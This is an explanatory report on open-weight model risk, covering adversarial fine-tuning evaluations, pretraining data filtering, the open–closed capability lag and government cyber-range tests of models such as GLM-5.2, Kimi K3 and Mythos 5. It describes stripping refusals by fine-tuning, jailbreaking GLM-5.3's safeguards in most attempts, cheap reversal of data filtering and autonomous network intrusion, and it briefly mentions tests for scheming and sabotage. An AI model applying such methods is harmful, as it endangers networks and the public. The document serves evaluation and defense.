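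The review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had one reference removed, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did not ask METR whether the release was wise, or what someone with more money than the assumed adversary could do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download those weights without paying for the retraining, even if the start-up meant no harm.

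OpenAI also left out self-improvement, the third category in its safety policy, which covers a model's ability to advance AI research. It tested only the unmodified model in that category. The researchers reasoned that gpt-oss was not close to the High level and that a little further training was unlikely to change this. That is plausible for a model that handled long tasks so badly, but the same reasoning would be weak for an open model that already works well as an agent. The omission also means the study has little bearing on loss of control.

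The study's comparison models are long out of date. The Next Web reports that SaferAI has since put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both closed models far newer than o3, on hacking and biology tasks. This doesn't make OpenAI wrong about August 2025, but the study is not evidence that current open models stay below o3 or that modifying them achieves little. OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

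### Thinking Machines' narrower test

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Thinking Machines Lab came closest that July with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model. The company trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling. One, Apollo Research, looked for loss-of-control behavior such as scheming and sabotage, which OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had not covered.

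The company says it removed refusals but did not train the model to excel at dangerous tasks. Its test therefore measured the capabilities Inkling already had, which may be well below what the model could do with such training. The company published its conclusion without the scores, so readers cannot check the claim of "comparable" performance. To its credit, it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, might make harmful capabilities easier to use, and it does not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard.

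Tse and colleagues now say that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before an open release. Z.ai helped write that recommendation and has yet to publish the weights of GLM-5.4, so that release should give an early indication of whether practice will change.

### Why the ceiling keeps rising after release

A developer can get more out of a base model than tests of an earlier release would show, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026. TechNode (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base as the already open GLM-5.2 but scored 50% higher on Z.ai's internal coding test. Z.ai credits the gain to post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. GLM-5.3 also became better at finding and exploiting security flaws, which Z.ai had specifically trained it to do. This worried the company enough that it held back the weights for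 two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai reported the 50% figure from its own test. It also has the staff, data and computing power of a model developer, so most outsiders starting from GLM-5.2 would probably have achieved less. But GLM-5.2 was available to everyone, and a company or state with similar resources could have done similar work without announcing it.

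A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Better agent software might correct some of the failings that limited gpt-oss, such as giving up early, and cheaper computing lets the same budget pay for more attempts. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for the extra performance, beyond what the developer advertised, that fairly simple changes can get from a model. They say researchers don't yet understand these overhangs well for open-weight models.

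The result of a test at launch may therefore not hold later or with a larger budget, so testers should report the date and budget with it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any material change to a model's training, its tools or the way they release it. But developers know only about their own changes, so outside experts also need to repeat old tests with new tools. Retesting matters most for the strongest open model, since attackers have little reason to improve an old model when they can download a better one. Small models are a partial exception because people can run them cheaply and in private.

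### Filtering the training data

A developer who wants to limit what a released model can be made to do has to act before release, and preferably before training. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, but further training usually restores it within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Filtering removes the hazardous text from the data before the model is trained. If it works, the model never learns the material, so it can't provide it even if an attacker removes its refusals.

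*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training data because they contained suspect terms. A more selective version passed suspect documents to a second automated check, and used less than 1% as much computing as training did. The study measured the effect with biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. On the version of the test that is hardest to answer by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did no measurable damage to their general knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the best alternative safeguards survived.

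The filtered models still answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defenses held when an attacker could both retrain the model and supply the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering may also make a model worse at finding such passages, since experts search a field better than novices do, though to their knowledge nobody had tested this in large models.

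Later work suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size in their tests, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 1,500 times larger.

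The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned, which is different from how much it costs to teach the model later. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured that cost in models that work with protein sequences (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). They left viral proteins out of the training data. The largest models lost the most ability on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, using about $80 of computing in the most expensive case.

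Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. The safeguard's strength therefore depends mostly on how hard those two requirements are to meet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless dataset in their experiments and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop a novice who can pay for little more than the computing. It is unlikely to stop a well-funded group with its own experts, though such a group also needs the model's help less.

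A weak filter may have no effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose biology data wasn't halved. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter a great deal. They also complain that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, which makes it hard to learn which details matter.

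How well filtering works also depends on the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Thinking Machines suggests that biology is a promising target for filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere, though it admits that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed. Hacking is a much less promising target because attackers and defenders use nearly the same skills, which also overlap with ordinary programming.

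Another approach concentrates a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release and could keep a complete version for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) demonstrates this only on tiny models, removing Spanish and the content of Wikipedia's biology articles. The paper predicts that the method would share filtering's weakness against information that a user supplies.

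Developers' practice lags behind this research. Many say they filter their data, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for individual harms to future training. Inkling's model card mentions filtering for "safety or other objectives" without naming any subject. Filtering protects people mainly when the developers of all the strongest open models do it, because an attacker can otherwise choose an unfiltered one.

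## How long after a closed model the same capability can be downloaded

Nearly every general capability that people can download today appeared first in a closed model, so closed models give some warning of what anyone will soon be able to run in private. That warning lasts as long as the open–closed lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Measurements of the lag from the past year or so range from about three to ten months, largely because people have measured different things.

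### Two ways to state the gap

The gap between open and closed models can be measured in time (how long ago a closed model first did as well) or in score (how far ahead the best closed model is now). Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its September 2026 figures give both measures for two Chinese open models on the day each came out.

| Open model | Score | First closed model to score as high | Time since then | Points behind the best closed model |
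|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 16, 2026) | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 210 days | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July 16, 2026) | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5, 2026) | 133 days | 5.2 |

Between open releases, the lag grows by one day every day. On July 15, GLM-5.2 was still the best open model on the index, and the lag had reached 239 days. Kimi K3's unveiling the next day cut it to 133 days. The lag on any single date therefore depends heavily on when models are released, so an average over several months is more informative. Epoch also dates K3 from its unveiling, but Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, so the lag until K3 could be downloaded was 144 days.

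The lag also depends on which open model is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. For most questions about risk, the shorter lag is the relevant one because an attacker can choose the better model.

All of these figures measure how old a closed capability was when open models matched it. People preparing for a dangerous capability usually want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. If the lag is growing, these figures will underestimate that time.

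### Turning many tests into one number

No single benchmark can track the lag for long, because models soon score near 100% and the test can no longer distinguish them. Newer models are also tested on different benchmarks from older ones. Psychologists developed item response theory to deal with the same problem in schools, when pupils sit different exams. It estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, using pupils who took more than one exam to link the exams.

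Epoch AI applies this to 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, describes the core of the approach as a statistical model that puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. According to Epoch AI's account of its method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of about 145, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. The computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together.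 The fit doesn't use release dates or who made each model.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. Epoch intends ten points to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but the effect on a particular test varies. By the formula, an eight-point gain would lift a model from 50% to about 84% on ARC-AGI, but only to about 65% on WeirdML. A specialized model can also score low overall despite excelling in its own field, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about one dangerous skill.

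*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simpler version with no separate slope. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Each 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

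CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. Unlike Epoch, which draws partly on scores from developers and public leaderboards, CAISI ran these models itself. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on rented servers, and it tested the closed models with their external filters switched off so that refusals would not make them look weaker.

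Even a careful tester has to make choices that affect the result. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Their scores were seven points lower on average. The gap closed completely at times, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

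In May 2026 Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months, or eight points, for the year so far. These two numbers seem inconsistent. Epoch AI later found that the frontier had advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining eight points takes about 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), rather than four.

Correcting for changes in Epoch's scale makes this slightly harder to explain. Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive, so although both analyses fix the same two models at 130 and 150, the other scores move. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of the open model Kimi K2.6 in the May data and 10.7 points ahead in the September data, though neither model had changed. On the May scores, the frontier rose by only about 12 points a year between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so an eight-point rise would take nearly eight months.

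Most of the explanation is in how Epoch AI defines catching up. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time using a random sample of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these runs. An open model can therefore count as caught up while its best-estimate score is still lower. In the October analysis, DeepSeek-V2 counted as caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher best-estimate score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

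The remaining difference of a month or two is probably noise. The eight-point gap has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, or roughly 6 to 9 months at 14 points a year. The frontier also advances in jumps, so using a yearly average to convert points to months is only approximate.

Six months is the better estimate of how old a closed model is when an open one equals it. Four months is the age of the newest closed model that an open one might equal, given the uncertainty. A cautious defender could sensibly plan around four months, but poorer data make that figure shorter. An open model with few test results has a very uncertain score, and the more uncertain its score, the more recent the closed models it can be counted as matching.

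For the same reason, the change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The October interval already included four months. Epoch also averaged over capability levels in October but over calendar days in May. The earlier period included well over a year in which the frontier moved much more slowly.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open source, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate is based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. With that lag, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the best closed model could manage a twelve-hour job, the best open model could manage one of about seven hours.

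### Public and private tests

Questions and answers from a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may train on tasks that closely resemble them. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability does. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers work harder at raising public scores. It says its own estimate may therefore understate the gap.

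CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include one software test of each kind.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public; fixing reported faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private; rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Leaked questions can't fully explain the difference, because the two closed models also switch order. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on one test and trails it by 17 on the other, so the tests evidently measure somewhat different skills. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test, whereas Z.ai had placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

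A broader comparison, posted on a discussion forum in 2026, covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 crossings, the recent lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

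Taken literally, this means public tests understate the gap by nearly half. But the private results might exaggerate the gap. People who run private tests often send their questions to open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics test in the private group, which could have raised closed models' scores. And all three tests of general reasoning were private, so if open models are weaker at reasoning, that would look the same as a difference between public and private tests.

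In both groups of tests, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterward. The groups share no benchmarks, so this trend is less likely to result from the choice of tests. The evidence for a longer lag on private tests is fairly good, but it doesn't establish that the lag is eight to ten months for every capability.

The lag also varies by skill. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. For cyberattack skills, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months from its July 2026 tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven.

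### Is the gap closing?

Analysts disagree about this even more than about the size of the gap. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the second era, which began with o1-preview, they took 8.5 months. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time roughly halves with each era.

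The forum comparison shows the opposite trend since early 2025, and Epoch's figures are consistent with little change. The sources disagree partly because SemiAnalysis measures the distance to the model that opened each era, so its figures don't show how far the frontier moved while open models were catching up. Three eras are also very few points for a trend, and SemiAnalysis chose the models and tests that represent each one. Its analysts say Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic's tools are better.

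Whether the gap appears to be closing can depend on the benchmark. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one popular index. The line reached zero on the date in the title, which was partly a joke. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, however, the gap had stayed almost constant at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's measurement still put the best open model three months behind.

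### Distillation and unreleased models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer can use it to copy some of what a closed model learned without repeating all of the original work. This shortens the lag to the extent that the new model acquires the skill. If the new model learns to produce the kind of answer that scores well on tests without becoming equally good at unfamiliar work, test results will make the lag look shorter than it is.

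It is unclear how much distillation helps open models catch up. SemiAnalysis considers it one reason that no closed developer's advance stays secret for long. Nathan Lambert thinks it helps open models keep pace on the main benchmarks, though not necessarily by much (*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Interconnects, April 2026). If distillation does matter, the lag depends partly on which models closed developers sell access to, because nobody can distill a model they can't query. A capability that a company keeps to itself might therefore take longer to appear in an open model than recent experience suggests.

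Companies keep models to themselves, at least for a while. SemiAnalysis says GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also considers Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, about 114 days passed before the related Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June. An open model that matched Fable 5 four months later would arrive nearly eight months after Anthropic first had the capability.

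Estimates based on release dates therefore understate how far ahead the closed developers are. Epoch AI warns that its own figures leave out models without enough public test results, including any that a company never releases. Lambert counts from when a capability exists inside a closed laboratory, and his estimate of the delay, 6 to 18 months, is longer than most. But open developers also finish their models before publishing them, so counting the months before release only for closed models would exaggerate the difference in technical skill.

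The right starting date depends on the question. Someone studying the race between companies would want to know when each model finished training. For public safety, the months between the end of training and release count as warning only if the developer tells defenders about the model or gives them access to it, because people outside the company can't prepare for a capability they don't know about.

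These comparisons can also overstate the effective lag on a particular task, because nearly all of them test open models as their developers released them, and later modification can raise a model's scores. CAISI, for example, did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed. The owner of a closed model can improve it too, but an attacker who reaches the model only through an interface can't make those improvements.

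### From downloading a model to running it

Lambert argued that the cost of computing would limit who could run an open model as powerful as Mythos, even though anyone could download it. He guessed that a model of its class might have 8 trillion parameters and need on the order of 100 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centers, which would cost about $10,000 a day. He wrote that an open version would give the best attackers better tools without handing "a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet."

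Lambert warned readers not to treat his numbers as fact, but they are useful for judging who would be excluded. At $10,000 a day, teenagers and most petty criminals couldn't afford to run the model, but a state easily could. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing, which would pay for 100 days of running Lambert's model. Existing open models are smaller than the one he had in mind. If cost scales with size, Kimi K3 would need about 35 chips and $3,500 a day.

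Most users avoid that cost by renting time on a hosted copy. One host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed model and scored three points lower on the Artificial Analysis index.

Hosting weakens Lambert's argument about who can use a very large model, but less so for misuse, because hosts can monitor their customers. Anyone who wants privacy has to rent or buy the chips and pay the full cost. Renting gives only partial privacy, since the cloud company knows who is paying but usually doesn't see what the model writes.

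The hardware needed to run a given level of capability also gets cheaper quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. In a more recent example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scores 145.0 on Epoch AI's index. It has 35 billion parameters and fits on a high-end consumer card when compressed. OpenAI's o3, the first closed model to score that high, came out 363 days earlier. Some large open models had come within a fraction of a point of that score by July 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, passed it that November.

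So for perhaps five to nine months after the first large open model reached that level of capability, running an open model that capable required expensive hardware. Compression usually reduces performance a little, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. Lambert's and Epoch's accounts are compatible, because Lambert describes the first open model to match the frontier and Epoch describes the much smaller ones that follow. But Epoch studied models far weaker than Mythos, and it isn't yet clear that developers can fit abilities like those of Mythos into a small model as quickly.

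## Cyberattack capability: the best-measured case

Researchers can measure hacking more directly than any other dangerous skill. A tester can give a model a simulated network to attack and see whether it gets in. A program scores the result, the test harms nobody, and another laboratory can repeat it. British, American and Japanese government institutes have published results for Chinese open-weight models. Together these form a fairly continuous record from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026.

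### Skill tasks and simulated networks

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 96 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of them in its July 2026 comparison so that it could include older models. It grades the tasks by who could typically solve them. Of the 70, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

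The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which specialists have arranged weaknesses into a chain. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work through the whole chain alone. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI averages the results of ten runs.

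The short tasks don't test planning, so a model could do well on them and still fail in a long operation. Ranges do test planning, but the ones AISI used in July had no defenders on duty, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Ranges also guarantee that a way in exists. When a model stalls, the testers can't always tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of the task. Neither test reproduces the consequences of failure for a real criminal, who may lose access to the target for good or go to prison.

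CAISI, the American counterpart, relies heavily on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The testers show the model where each flaw is and score how much control it gains over the program, so the benchmark measures skill at exploiting flaws but not at finding them.

### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

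CAISI tested the main open models of 2025 on two older sets of hacking exercises, with two closed models for comparison.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss (open) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
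| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |

Between the releases of R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, the best open score nearly doubled on one test and nearly tripled on the other. Open models still mostly trailed closed ones, though the open model gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Cybench and much lower on CVE-Bench. AISI internally tested open models released between January and September 2025 and put them 6 to 10 months behind the closed frontier. It has published only that range, so outsiders can't check how it got those numbers.

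The institute first published a comparison in July 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models lagged further behind on the ranges. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 had, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

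AISI summarizes these results as a gap of four to seven months. It gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. But a real intrusion is more like a range than a short task, so the longer lag may be a better guide to what these two models added to an attacker's options.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed models.

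| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

The margins are standard errors, and most of the differences are many times larger. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Its refusals evidently depend on whether a request sounds malicious, which technical work doesn't.

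Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek completed little of the range, so it is fairer to compare costs on short tasks that both models being compared solved every time. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running a private copy could cost more.

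### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was well below the best closed models. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models, which the two institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. K3 did not gain full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the American models did so in 20 on average.

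GLM-5.2's score here is three points higher than the one CAISI published two weeks earlier for the same model on the same benchmark, so small differences between reports shouldn't be taken too seriously. The gap between 32 and 76 is much larger than that and should be.

Shen presents the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models, which is fair if the question is who leads. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful, and less comforting, for someone worried about what people can download. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 only a month later. The best closed models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the entire range in one of its ten runs, which closed models had been doing since the spring. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed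 it to and gave it initial access.

K3's weakness at building exploits was reassuring for only a few weeks, until Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model can build complete exploits without human help, an ability they had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in that comparison. But its view of GLM-5.3's capability has outside support from a September CAISI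 assessment, cited by Fasano and colleagues, that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at that point.

The most concrete result comes from Epoch AI, which tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser in October. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their source code some time before the update reaches users. For six releases, GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working attacks on the version people were still using, at roughly $1,000 each. Millions of people run Firefox, but the researchers did not attack any of them. The result suggests that software makers who develop in public need to ship fixes faster.

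In the same month, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on a version of Epoch's capability index built from cyber tests. Measured from its launch date, GLM-5.3 therefore matched closed models from January or February 2026, which is about where AISI and CAISI had already placed the weaker GLM-5.2. The estimates can't all be exactly right, but testers who use different tasks will probably disagree by a couple of months.

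### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

In July, AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month gap did not predict whether open models would match the latest closed ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and no open model had yet repeated them, though one had by December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares Moonshot's model with one that Anthropic released in June under tight restrictions.

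AISI built three new ranges with stronger security for the tests. The Doing Life network represents a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the weaker login methods are disabled (Faisal 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). AISI gave both models the same tools. It ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it.

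*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy. Two newer closed models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed it a week earlier.

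Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, not counting failed runs. If a failed run costs about the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend around $140 per break-in, which is still trivial compared with what a skilled person charges for several days' work.

Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, with weights in early November, so the lag on these ranges was roughly four to five months. The release changed more for attackers than a tie between the two models implies. Anthropic limits who can use Mythos and blocks dangerous requests, and in June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals altogether. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tests and which AISI calls the first open-weight model at this level.

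K3.1 Pro might have been even stronger if Moonshot had not filtered hacking material out of its training data. Nobody outside the company can tell, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. The result fits the view that filtering training data is a poor way to limit hacking ability.

### What ten runs can establish

Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten runs on Doing Life and Mythos 5 in two of ten, which does not show that Kimi is the better attacker. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for Kimi and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. Kimi's true rate could be several times higher or lower than Mythos 5's. Calling the two models "comparable" is accurate if it means that AISI found no clear difference, but ten runs per model could easily miss a fairly large one.

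AISI would need about 300 runs of each model to reliably distinguish one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time. At $42 a run, the Kimi runs would cost less than $13,000, so computing cost is probably not the main obstacle.

A score of zero is especially easy to overinterpret. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try will fail all ten tries about 35% of the time. So when one model completes a range once in ten tries and another never does, the two may be equally good.

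Ten runs are enough to show large differences. On The Last Ones, the best closed model succeeded in seven of ten runs and Kimi K3 in one. Two equally capable models would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. A single success is also enough to show that an attack is possible. Someone with a 30% chance per attempt has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, provided that the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. Someone might notice them on a real network, but a criminal looking for money can move on to another company.

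The other weakness of these results is the small number of networks, which more runs wouldn't fix. Ten thousand attempts on Doing Life would give a very precise success rate for that network, but they wouldn't show how the model does against a hospital with different software.

### A steady lag and a rising level

AISI says its December results suggest that the gap has "broadly held" while the level of openly available capability has risen. Both can be true because the lag measures how far open models are behind the leading models, not how capable either group is.

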